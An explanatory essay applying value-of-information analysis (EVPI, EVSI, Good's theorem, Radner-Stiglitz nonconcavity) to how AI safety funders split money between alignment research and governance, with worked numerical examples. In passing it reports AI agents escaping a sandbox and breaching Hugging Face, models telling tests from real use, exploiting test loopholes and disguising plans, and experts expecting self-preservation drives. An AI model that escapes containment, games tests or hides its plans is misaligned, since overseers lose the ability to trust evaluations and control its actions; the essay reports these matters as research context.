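# The value of information in AI safety research funding

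## The funding decision and the uncertainties behind it

In decision analysis, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect a choice to turn out with a piece of information than without it. Oil companies have long used the idea to decide whether to pay for a seismic survey before they drill. Funders of AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, face a similar choice between acting on what they believe now and paying to find out more first.

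A funder with $100 million could pay for technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It could pay for governance work, meaning the policy, law and international coordination that shape how companies and states build and use AI. Or it could spend a small part of the money on studying which would help more, and hold the rest until the results come in.

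The sum is realistic, since the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic plans to give away $100 million this year, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The options are realistic too. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million to a single new alignment organisation, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Governance grants tend to be far smaller. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so $100 million would cover dozens of projects. The funder is choosing between one large laboratory and dozens of policy teams, with no obvious unit for comparing what they produce.

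People have tried to compare them anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview from about 2017 with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes his colleague Max Dalton's mathematical model of how extra money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. Technical projects fitted the model best because their feedback loops are clearer. Strategic work might matter just as much, but its effect was hard to quantify. The study our funder is considering could also easily measure one option better than the other, and a careless reader would assume the option that was easier to measure was the better one.

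Delaying funding also has a drawback, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* therefore treats money that arrives today as worth more than money that arrives in two years.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and why experts disagree

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. The most extreme of these risks are catastrophic, meaning they could kill as many people as a severe pandemic or a world war, or do damage from which humanity never recovers. Somebody might use AI to develop a biological weapon, or there might be a loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. From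 evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents run by OpenAI broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That escape was much less serious than a permanent loss of control, but it ought to change some estimates of the risk.

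Those estimates start very far apart. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. To find out why experts disagree, Field surveyed 111 people with a professional or graduate-level background in machine learning. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw future AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the risks. The other group saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation.

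The clusters are less distinct than they sound, since 77% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both views. Unfamiliar vocabulary may explain some of the disagreement. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, which refers to the hypothesis that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. This doesn't show that reading about the ideas would change their minds, since people who already worry are the most likely to read about them. The sample is also limited, because only about one in ten of the people Field invited replied, and around ten of those who did were safety researchers,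 most of them from a single fellowship programme.

The survey shows funders that the split, which forecasting studies have also measured, is partly over factual questions. Research could in principle inform whether an advanced system develops goals of its own and whether an off switch keeps working.

### Who decides

An answer is worth something only to somebody who can act on it, which here means philanthropic funders, AI developers and governments.

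Philanthropic funders pay for much of the safety work done outside AI companies. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest, and gets most of its money from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists ten others, some of which make grants of only a few thousand dollars. Much more money may be coming. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic has said it will commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, a stake that The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* puts at around $100 billion if the company reaches the valuation investors have in mind. No one knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. TNW points out that it also depends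 on share prices, so a fall in AI stocks would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies. But if even a modest fraction goes to safety, a finding about where safety money does most good will affect far larger sums than it would have a few years ago.

AI developers decide what to train, when to release it and which safeguards to attach. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. The people best placed to answer some of the open questions therefore have reasons not to share the answers. Developers sometimes act as funders too. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes OpenAI's $7.5 million commitment to The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment researchers outside the big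 laboratories.

Governments set binding rules under what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects comes in slowly. A government may entrench measures that don't work if it acts early, or leave the public exposed if it waits for conclusive data.

The value of the same finding can vary greatly depending on who uses it. Suppose a study showed convincingly that a popular safety technique fails on more capable models. If they believed it, a foundation could redirect some grants, a developer might hold back a product, and a government might change the conditions of release for every developer in its jurisdiction. The foundation moves the least money of the three, but it may well be the most likely to read the study and act on it.

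### Paying to learn and paying to reduce risk

Uncertainty-resolving research is research funded because its answer could change a later decision. It includes forecasting, capability measurement and feasibility studies. Direct risk reduction is work meant to lower the chance of catastrophe itself, whether or not it also answers a question. Examples include a better safeguard against misuse or a training method that makes a model less likely to pursue the wrong goal.

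The distinction between buying information and buying direct risk reduction doesn't match the older one between technical and strategic work that Cotton-Barratt's interview relies on. A laboratory experiment to see whether an alignment method could work at all is technical work meant to inform, while negotiating an agreement between two governments is strategic work meant to lower the risk. What a funder is buying depends on why it pays. It is buying direct risk reduction if it would still pay knowing that no later decision could change, and it is buying information if it would still pay knowing that the work itself would leave the risk unchanged.

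Plenty of work passes both tests. Evaluations of AI models are the clearest example. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and so released them with additional safeguards. Although the results were inconclusive, the evaluations changed a decision about the release and also pointed to a fault the developers could address. Resolution's grant also serves both purposes. It is meant to speed up progress on alignment "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard", and evidence that alignment is hard would matter mainly for what other people did next. Anyone adding up spending on information has to decide how much of each such grant to count.

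The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A prior is the probability that somebody holds before a finding, and a posterior is the probability they hold after it. Our funder might begin with a prior that strongly favours alignment research, read the study, and end with a posterior that favours it a little less. If alignment research still has the higher expected value, the funder has learned something but will spend the $100 million the same way.

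### Five questions and the decisions they could change

A strategic uncertainty is an open question about AI whose answer could change what funders, developers or governments should do. Of the many such questions, these five come up repeatedly, and each bears on an identifiable decision.

The choice between funding work that pays off soon and work that needs decades depends partly on how fast capabilities will advance. In an example from Cotton-Barratt's interview, researchers should perhaps stick to essentials such as making systems more transparent if human-level AI is five years away, but can do more theory if it is thirty years away. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically. At Coefficient Giving, one team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams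 hedge across timelines. The head of its AI safety grantmaking, whose own timelines have shortened, still thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines turn out to be long. For those grants, a perfect forecast would be worth rather little, because the funder would make them either way.

The $100 million choice depends most directly on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, developers may solve it in the ordinary course of building products, and a philanthropist's money is better spent elsewhere. If it is difficult but tractable, technical research looks like the best use of the money. If it is close to impossible in the time available, the money should probably go to governance that slows development down. A funder who learns only that alignment is harder than expected might therefore need to know how much harder before reallocating any money.

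Developers and regulators would like to rely on tests before release, but it is uncertain whether anyone can detect deceptive behaviour in models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that in experiments models have exploited loopholes in tests and learned to disguise their plans to do so. If detection works, a developer can reasonably release a model that passes. If it doesn't, the developer needs safeguards that hold up even when the model is working against them (an approach called AI control), and governments would be unwise to build rules around test results. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will also spoil any other study that depends on watching how it behaves.

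Another uncertainty is whether rival states can coordinate. If the leading AI powers could agree on limits and check that the others were keeping to them, diplomacy and verification technology would be strong candidates for governance money. If they can't, a funder should prefer measures that one country can take alone, and a government has less reason to restrain its own companies in the hope that others will follow. Evidence on this question is hard to find. Even a shared reading of the facts, a much smaller step than an agreement to restrain development, has gaps. Bengio and colleagues list China but not the United States among the countries that nominated experts to their advisory panel.

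What AI safety funders should pay for depends partly on how quickly governments respond to incidents. If an alarming event reliably led to legislation within months, it would make sense to draft good laws in advance. If the response takes years, funders should support institutions that can act in the meantime and press developers to commit beforehand to what they will do. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor in an interview reported by TNW that guardrails are a natural job for philanthropy because government will not move as fast. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI did bring in two outside organisations, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood depends on philanthropic money, including a grant of about $36 million from Coefficient Giving.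 Berger isn't a neutral witness, since he runs the largest supplier of such funding, and a single incident is weak evidence of how governments will behave after the next one.

### Whether spending on answers is too low

The claim at issue is that funders, developers and governments spend far less on answering questions like these than the answers are worth. It has some intuitive appeal because the sums at stake are growing, the disagreements are wide, and Coefficient Giving, which approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, has been shortening the investigations it makes before each grant. Yet Coefficient Giving also recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks the trajectory of AI, with $68 million over three years, a large sum to spend on information. It also describes staff time as the main limit on its impact, and more careful study would use more staff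 time.

A small budget doesn't prove that a question is neglected. Perhaps nobody would act on the answer, or no study could produce it in time, however well funded. To judge whether a question is neglected, one needs to know how valuable the answer would be to whoever would act on it, how much money and time it would take to get, and how much people already spend looking for it. Current spending is the easiest of these to look up, which may be why arguments about neglect so often consider nothing else.

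## The value of perfect information

No study of a question can be worth more than learning the answer for certain, so decision analysts usually put a price on certainty before they price any study. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the payoff a decision-maker can expect if they learn the truth and then choose, minus the payoff they can expect from the best single choice they could make now. As a formula:

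EVPI = E[max u(a, s)] − max E[u(a, s)]

Here u(a, s) is the payoff of action a when the world is in state s, max is the maximum over actions, and E is the expected value over states. Max and E appear in a different order in the two terms because the decision-maker learns the state before choosing an action in the first term and after choosing in the second.

Suppose our funder with $100 million thinks there is a 60% chance that alignment is tractable and a 40% chance that it is hard. It can spend the money on technical research or governance work. It measures the payoff as the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

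| | Tractable (60%) | Hard (40%) | Expected cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Governance work | 4 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Whichever is better, once the funder knows the truth | 10 | 6 | 8.4 |

If the funder has to choose now, it should pick technical research, which has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 basis points. If it could first learn which case is true, it would pick technical research in the tractable case and governance work in the hard case, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 basis points. The EVPI is the difference, 2.0 basis points.

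*The value of information*, a set of course notes from Linköping University, calculates EVPI differently, as the expected loss from the best action available now. The loss is how far that action falls short of whatever would have been best. Technical research loses nothing if alignment is tractable and 5 basis points if it is hard, so the expected loss is 40% of 5, which is again 2.0 basis points. This method makes it easier to see that all of the value comes from the 40% chance that alignment is hard, since perfect information would not change the funder's decision if alignment is tractable.

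The calculation treats a gamble between a 10-point cut and a 1-point cut as equivalent to a certain cut of 6.4 points. This would be questionable for money, because most people prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. It is much more reasonable for the probability of a single catastrophe, because a funder that only cares whether the catastrophe happens faces the same overall chance of it either way.

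### Origins, and Good's theorem

The idea came out of business schools and engineering departments around 1960. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Robert Schlaifer measured the value of information in 1959 as an expected gain in money. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), measured it as an expected gain in utility, a number representing how strongly a decision-maker prefers an outcome. The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard, who published "Information Value Theory" in 1966, used the buying price, the most a decision-maker should pay for the information.

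*Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints that paper alongside one from 1968 in which Matheson uses such a ceiling. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost. It expects to make $281,250 if it bids on what it knows now, and $291,667 if it can find out the cost first. Building a prototype would reveal the cost of the work but would itself cost $20,000. Since the knowledge is worth at most $10,417, the company can rule out the prototype.

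EVPI can be zero but never negative. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result that also covers imperfect information: a lone rational agent never lowers its expected payoff by looking at free information before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies two forerunners, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and a note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey that was eventually published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

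Suppose the funder is about to back technical research when somebody offers it a free report. Whatever the report contains, the funder can still back technical research afterwards, so its best option after reading is at least as good, on its updated beliefs, as technical research. The funder's updated estimates for technical research, weighted by how likely it currently thinks each possible finding is, average out to today's 6.4. If the funder could predict which way the report would move its estimate, it should have moved the estimate already. The informed choice must therefore be worth at least 6.4 in expectation, and more if there is any chance of a finding that would make governance work look strictly better.

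This relies on several premises:

- The report is free in every sense, including the delay and the staff time needed to read it.
- The funder updates by conditionalisation, which means that its new probability for a claim is the one it already assigned to that claim on the assumption that the finding was true.
- The funder then chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff.
- Reading the report changes neither the options nor the facts that determine how well they work.

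Good's second premise was that the agent becomes certain of what it learns. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, showed that the result also holds for evidence that shifts a probability without making the agent certain, provided the agent updates by a rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. This is useful for AI safety, where a finding may be in doubt.

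The other premises are harder to do without. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and goes through what the proof presupposes. For an AI safety funder, I'd expect

 the last premise to be the easiest to break. If a research team hears that its funder is holding back money until a study is finished, some of its staff may leave, and technical research is then a worse option than it was before. Good's agent also acts alone. Where several parties respond to one another, as *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) shows, more information can leave a player worse off.

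### From basis points to money

To decide how much to pay a researcher, a funder needs to know what 2.0 basis points are worth in dollars. It could put a price on the catastrophe and multiply, but people disagree enormously about that price. A funder doesn't need to set one if its budget is fixed, so that information can change where the money goes but not how much there is.

Assume for now that risk reduction is proportional to spending, so that half the money buys half the reduction. Call the budget B and the cost of learning the truth c. After paying for the answer, the funder has B − c left for grants and expects them to cut risk by 8.4 × (B − c)/B basis points. This beats the 6.4 it could have had without the answer as long as

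c < B(1 − 6.4/8.4)

For a funder with $100 million, the most it would be worth paying for a perfect answer is about $24 million. At $10 million, the answer would be a good purchase, because the remaining $90 million would cut risk by an expected 7.6 basis points, compared with 6.4 without the answer. At $24 million, the funder would gain nothing, because the remaining $76 million would cut risk by 7.6 basis points if alignment is tractable and 4.6 if it is hard, for an expected 6.4. A real study gives only a partial answer, so it would have to cost less.

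The ceiling is higher if somebody pays for the research on top of the budget, so that the full $100 million still goes to grants. The extra money could have bought more technical research instead. At 6.4 basis points per $100 million, it would take about $31 million to cut risk by another 2.0 basis points, so the study is the better purchase at any price below that. This ceiling is B(8.4/6.4 − 1), a simple case of the cost-effectiveness formula that Barrett (2017) derived for global catastrophic risks in *Value of GCR Information*. The two ceilings differ because a study paid for out of the budget displaces grants that the funder would have chosen knowing the truth, while a study paid for on top displaces grants chosen without knowing it.

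Neither calculation uses the size of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the funder can expect to save 6,400 lives without the answer and 8,400 with it. If it would kill 8 billion, the figures are 5.12 million and 6.72 million. The ratio is the same, so the ceiling is $24 million in both cases. The severity of the catastrophe therefore can't by itself justify spending more of a fixed budget on studies, because the grants that the studies displace are meant to prevent the same catastrophe.

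The stakes cancel only if both options guard against the same loss. If technical research mainly prevented extinction while governance work mainly prevented disasters that humanity could recover from, the funder would have to decide how much worse extinction is, and its answer would affect the ceiling.

With the same proportions, the value of perfect information rises in proportion to the budget. A funder deciding on a $2 million governance grant should pay at most about $480,000 for it, while one deciding on a $160 million award, the size of Resolution's if all its conditions are met, could pay up to $38 million. The budget, B, includes only money that the answer could still redirect. If our funder had already promised $60 million to a laboratory, B would be $40 million and the ceiling would fall to $9.5 million.

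A ceiling in dollars can also mislead a funder that runs several programmes. If every payoff in the table were a tenth as large, the EVPI would fall to 0.2 basis points, but the ceiling would stay at $24 million. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that expected gain and buying price always rank information in the same order across different decisions only if utility is linear. That proof covers decisions where the payoff and the price are both in money. Our funder pays in dollars and gains basis points, so the two rankings can differ even if its utility is linear. To divide a research budget between programmes, the funder should compare the basis points each study would gain per dollar.

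Proportional returns are a strong assumption, since funders tend to make the best grants first. If the effect of each option instead grew with the square root of the money spent on it, quadrupling the spending would only double the effect. The funder would then do best to hedge by putting 64% of the money into technical research and 36% into governance, and would expect to cut risk by 8.0 basis points. Knowing the truth would raise that to 8.9. The EVPI more than halves, to 0.9 basis points, because the hedge already protects the funder against being wrong. The ceiling falls by much less, to $19 million, because the dollars given up would be the last ones in each programme, which do the least good.

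### When certainty is worth nothing, and when it is worth most

If returns are proportional again and we change one number in the original table, so that governance work cuts risk by only 0.5 basis points if alignment is hard, technical research is the better option in both states and the EVPI is zero. The funder is as unsure about alignment as before, and the payoff from its grant still varies tenfold depending on whether alignment is hard. It may badly want to know the answer, but it shouldn't pay to find out, because no answer would change what it funds.

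With the original payoffs, the EVPI depends on the probability q that the funder assigns to alignment being hard. Technical research is worth 10 − 9q and governance work is worth 4 + 2q, so the two are equal when q is 6/11, or about 54.5%. The EVPI is 5q below that point and 6(1 − q) above it.

| Probability that alignment is hard | Best choice now | EVPI in basis points | Ceiling from a fixed $100 million |
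|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Technical research | 0.5 | $5 million |
| 40% | Technical research | 2.0 | $24 million |
| 54.5% | Either | 2.7 | $35 million |
| 70% | Governance work | 1.8 | $25 million |
| 90% | Governance work | 0.6 | $9 million |

The EVPI peaks where the funder is indifferent between its options. This happens slightly above 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty about alignment, because wrongly choosing governance work loses 6 basis points, while wrongly choosing technical research loses 5. The funder therefore needs somewhat better than even odds before it switches to governance work.

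The table also shows that the same question can be worth very different amounts to people with different beliefs. Suppose two funders have $100 million each, and one is 90% sure that alignment is tractable while the other is 90% sure that it is hard. Neither should pay more than $9 million to find out who is right. An observer with the same budget who gave both views equal weight would put the probability that alignment is tractable at 50% and be willing to pay up to $31 million. Strong disagreement therefore makes a question look worth settling to an observer, even though the more confident the two sides are, the less reason they have to pay for an answer. Yampolskiy and LeCun may be in a similar position to the two funders.

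### One question at a time

A funder is unsure about several things at once, and a study normally addresses only one of them. The value of perfect information about a single parameter is what the funder would expect to gain by learning that parameter for certain while everything else stays uncertain. For each possible value of the parameter, the best action is the one with the highest payoff averaged over whatever is still unknown. The value of perfect information is the average of those best payoffs across the parameter's possible values, minus the expected payoff of the best choice now.

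Suppose our funder also doesn't know whether rival states can coordinate. It puts the chance at 50%, whether alignment is tractable or hard. If alignment is tractable, governance work cuts risk by 7 basis points with coordination and 1 without. If alignment is hard, the figures are 10 and 2. These average to 4 and 6, as before, so technical research is still the best choice now, and learning whether alignment is tractable is still worth 2.0.

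If the funder learned only that states can coordinate, it would switch to governance work, which would then be worth 8.2 basis points against 6.4 for technical research, a gain of 1.8. If it learned that they can't, it would stay with technical research and gain nothing. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the information is worth 0.9 basis points, or about $12 million from the fixed budget.

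Both answers together are worth 2.0 basis points, the same as the answer about alignment alone, and not the 2.9 obtained by adding the two values. Once the funder knows whether alignment is tractable, learning whether states can coordinate would not change its choice. If alignment is tractable, technical research beats governance work by 10 to 7 when states can coordinate and by 10 to 1 when they can't. If alignment is hard, governance work is better by 10 to 1 when states can coordinate and by 2 to 1 when they can't.

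Adding the values of separate answers can also understate what they are worth together. For example, a hypothetical programme to detect deception in AI models would cut risk by 20 basis points if deceptive models leave traces and developers adopt the resulting tests, and by nothing otherwise. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of holding, and the alternative is a grant certain to cut risk by 11 basis points. Learning that one condition holds raises the programme's expected risk reduction only to 10 basis points, so the funder would still choose the alternative, and either answer alone is worth nothing. Both answers together are worth 2.25 basis points, because there is a 25% chance that both conditions hold, in which case the funder would switch to the programme and cut risk by a further 9 basis points.

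Valuing each open question separately is therefore a poor guide to what a whole research agenda is worth. The funder has to value the questions together and revalue the remaining ones whenever one is answered. If it had commissioned studies of both alignment and coordination, and a conclusive answer on alignment arrived first, it should cancel the coordination study and put any money it could recover into grants.

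## Studies that give only partial answers

Our funder is unlikely to find anyone who can tell it for certain whether alignment is tractable. A research team could test current methods on current models and extrapolate to more capable ones, but the extrapolation might be wrong. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of a study that gives an imperfect signal like this. The formula is the one for EVPI, except that the decision-maker sees the study's result before choosing instead of the truth:

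EVSI = E[max E[u(a, s) | z]] − max E[u(a, s)]

Here z is the result, and E[u(a, s) | z] is the expected payoff of action a once the funder has updated on z. The outer E averages over the results the study might produce. The funder has to calculate this before any data exist. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* points out that this requires a model of how the data would come out.

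Suppose the study's result is either "tractable" or "hard", and is right 80% of the time whichever is true. As before, the funder starts with a 40% probability that alignment is hard, and would back technical research for an expected cut in risk of 6.4 basis points.

1. List the possible results and their probabilities. A "hard" result can be correct (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32) or a false alarm (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12), so its probability is 44%. A "tractable" result has the other 56%.
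2. Update on each result by Bayes' rule, which here means dividing the probability that alignment is hard and the result occurs by the total probability of the result. After a "hard" result, the probability that alignment is hard is 0.32/0.44, or 73%. After a "tractable" result it is 0.08/0.56, or 14%.
3. Choose the best action after each result. At 73%, governance work is worth 5.45 basis points and technical research 3.45, so the funder switches. At 14%, technical research is worth 8.71 and governance work 4.29, so it doesn't.
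4. Average the payoffs of those choices: 0.44 × 5.45 + 0.56 × 8.71 = 7.28.
5. Subtract the payoff without the study: 7.28 − 6.4 = 0.88.

The EVSI is 0.88 basis points, less than half the 2.0 basis points that certainty would be worth, even though the study is right four times out of five. A correct "hard" result gains the funder 5 basis points, but after a false alarm the funder pays for governance work when technical research would have done 6 basis points better. With a fixed budget of $100 million, the funder could justify spending at most about $12 million on the study, compared with $24 million on a perfect answer.

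False alarms reduce a study's value more than missed hard problems do. Cutting the false alarm rate by ten percentage points adds 0.36 basis points to the EVSI, while catching a hard problem ten points more often adds 0.2. A study that catches 70% of hard cases with 10% false alarms is therefore worth 1.04 basis points, while one that catches 90% with 30% false alarms is worth 0.72. The funder should ask for the first, more cautious design, even though both are right 80% of the time on average across the two states.

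All of this assumes that the funder will act on the result. The probability that a decision-maker does so is called uptake. If uptake is only 50%, perhaps because the board is already attached to technical research, the EVSI halves to 0.44 basis points and the ceiling falls to about $6 million.

### How accurate a study has to be

A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to this funder, because the funder would back technical research whatever the result. A "hard" result would raise the probability that alignment is hard from 40% to 50%, still short of the 54.5% at which governance work becomes the better choice. A "tractable" result would lower it to 31%.

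The funder's prior odds that alignment is hard are 2 to 3, and it switches only once they reach 6 to 5, so a "hard" result has to multiply the odds by 1.8 to change its decision. A result from a study with accuracy r multiplies them by r/(1 − r), which reaches 1.8 when r is 9/14, or about 64%. Above that threshold, the EVSI is 5.6r − 3.6.

| Accuracy in either state | Probability of "hard" after a "hard" result | EVSI in basis points | Ceiling from a fixed $100 million |
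|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0 | $0 |
| 64% | 54.5% | 0 | $0 |
| 70% | 61% | 0.32 | $5 million |
| 80% | 73% | 0.88 | $12 million |
| 90% | 86% | 1.44 | $18 million |
| 100% | 100% | 2.0 | $24 million |

How accurate a study must be to change a funder's mind depends on what the funder already believes. A funder that sees only a 20% chance that alignment is hard would need an accuracy of about 83% before a "hard" result could change its mind, so the 80% accurate study would be worthless to it. A funder that is 90% sure alignment is hard would need about 88% before an "easy" result could do so.

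Weak studies can still be worth funding together. If two 60% studies make independent errors and both find that alignment is hard, the probability that it is hard reaches 60% and the funder switches. The pair is worth 0.14 basis points, or up to about $2 million, although either study alone is worth nothing. A funder that assessed proposals one at a time would reject both. Independent errors are hard to get, though. If both teams test the same methods on the same models, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second study will add little to the first.

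### Why the first dollars can buy nothing

Suppose that a study with no funding is no better than a coin toss, and that every $200,000 raises its accuracy by one percentage point. A study that costs less than $2.9 million is then not accurate enough to use. If the funder spends $2 million, it gets a study that is 60% accurate, which it can't use, and has $2 million less for grants. If it spends $6 million, it gets a study that is 80% accurate and expects to cut risk by 6.8 basis points with the remaining $94 million.

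*Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* describes a minimum scale at which people should acquire information. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz had proved a general version of this result in 1984. They showed that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero for somebody who starts with none. If a large amount of information is worth something, its value must therefore rise at an increasing rate over some range. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) extends the theorem and discusses its consequences. Buyers avoid small quantities, their demand jumps when the price falls far enough, and people tend to specialise in producing information.

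The result also holds when the funder can split its budget. In the version of the example where each grant's effect grows with the square root of the money, the funder hedges and shifts the split a little after any study result. The 60% study is then worth something, but only 0.03 basis points, while the 80% study is worth 0.28. The 80% study improves on a coin toss by three times as much as the 60% study, but is worth about ten times as much.

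Roughly, Chade and Schlee's conditions are these:

- The probability of each result changes smoothly as spending rises from zero.
- A little research moves beliefs only a little, whatever the result.
- A small change in beliefs never makes the best choice jump.

Without research, the funder has no results to respond to, so it makes a single fixed choice. The first dollar of research makes some results slightly more likely in one state than in the other, but this helps only if the funder's choice depends on the result. Adjusting the choice slightly gains almost nothing by itself, because the funder was already making the best choice for its beliefs. The gain from research depends on the product of these two small changes, so it is very small.

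Each of these conditions can fail. The best choice changes abruptly if the funder starts out indifferent. With a prior of 54.5%, any result is enough to settle the decision, and the 60% study is worth 0.55 basis points, or almost $10 million. Weak evidence is therefore most useful to funders who are nearly indifferent between their options.

Beliefs can also change abruptly, as in one of Chade and Schlee's counterexamples, where a little research usually finds nothing useful but occasionally reveals the truth outright. Suppose a small project has a 1% chance of conclusively demonstrating that alignment is hard, if it is hard, and otherwise produces nothing. That project is worth 0.02 basis points, or about $300,000, and a 2% chance would be worth twice as much, so research in this case has value from the first dollar spent.

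Some economists have avoided the result by measuring research in independent observations. The first few observations quickly distinguish the possible states, so they can have positive value from the start for a decision-maker who can adjust by degrees. This doesn't help a funder choosing between two indivisible grants, because a few noisy observations will almost never change its choice. It also doesn't guarantee diminishing returns, since Chade and Schlee construct a case in which each further observation is worth more than the last. They also show that relabelling the units won't remove the problem as long as the first unit costs something.

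*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a test that depends only on how research produces evidence. If research passes the test, the first dollar spent on it is worth nothing, whatever the decision-maker's preferences. Otherwise, it is worth something to at least some possible decision-maker.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives the most useful reply for a funder. It measures the amount of information by how far beliefs should move on average, using a measure such as the expected fall in entropy (a standard gauge of uncertainty), and lets the decision-maker pick the best study of each size. Information then has positive marginal value from the start, and that marginal value never rises as the amount of information grows. If an adversary picks the study instead, the marginal value of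 the first bit of information is almost always zero. The best small study for our funder would seldom come out "hard", but when it did, it would move the funder past its threshold. Whitmeyer assumes that every kind of study is available, which isn't guaranteed in any research field. Still, a funder with a small research budget should probably look for studies with a small chance of producing decisive evidence before paying for a slightly better average opinion.

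### Research of unknown difficulty

The chance that those long shots succeed is hard to estimate when nobody knows how much work an answer will take. Cotton-Barratt (2014) wrote about this problem at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, using nuclear fusion as his worked example.

His model, which Cotton-Barratt sets out in a companion post, treats a problem as having a fixed difficulty D. Nothing happens until people have spent D on it, and then they solve it completely. He is interested in cases where people don't know D even to within a factor of ten. Their beliefs will then be spread widely over orders of magnitude, and he approximates them as flat on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is

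log(z/x)/log(y/x)

so every doubling of the total is equally likely to bring the answer. If people have already spent z without success, the chance that one more dollar will do it is 1/(z × ln(y/z)). The z in the denominator means that a dollar does most where people have spent least.

To turn this into a value, Cotton-Barratt multiplies by the benefit B of having the solution a year sooner, and gets kB/z. B measures the problem's scale, 1/z its neglectedness and k its tractability. Tractability tends to matter least, because k depends on the logarithm of the guess about how much more work is needed. For the same chance of success, needing a thousand times the spending to date instead of a hundred lowers the value of an extra dollar by only a third. For fusion, he assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1 trillion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending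 had risen a hundredfold. A version of the formula that uses annual spending then gave $22 of benefit for each extra dollar.

Suppose our funder has $100 million, people have already spent $5 million trying to establish whether alignment is tractable, and there is a 50% chance of a conclusive answer before total spending reaches $500 million. Under the model, another $1 million has about a 2% chance of finding the answer. The answer is worth 2.0 basis points of risk reduction to the funder, so that chance is worth 0.04 basis points. Spending the $1 million on technical research would cut risk by 0.064 basis points, so it is the better use of the money. Tractability research becomes the better use once the answer could redirect more than about $160 million, whether one funder holds that money or several do. If people had already spent $50 million without success, and there were still a 50%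 chance of an answer before the total grew a hundredfold, the threshold would be about $1.5 billion.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, the first dollars are the most valuable, while under Radner and Stiglitz's theorem they can be worthless. Both can be right, because they describe different kinds of research. In the model, the answer arrives all at once, so beliefs jump, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. Finding a training method that reliably makes models deceptive, or proving that some class of safeguards can't work, might change beliefs this suddenly. Surveys of experts and forecasts of capabilities seem to change them more gradually, so a small budget is likely to leave the funder's decision unchanged.

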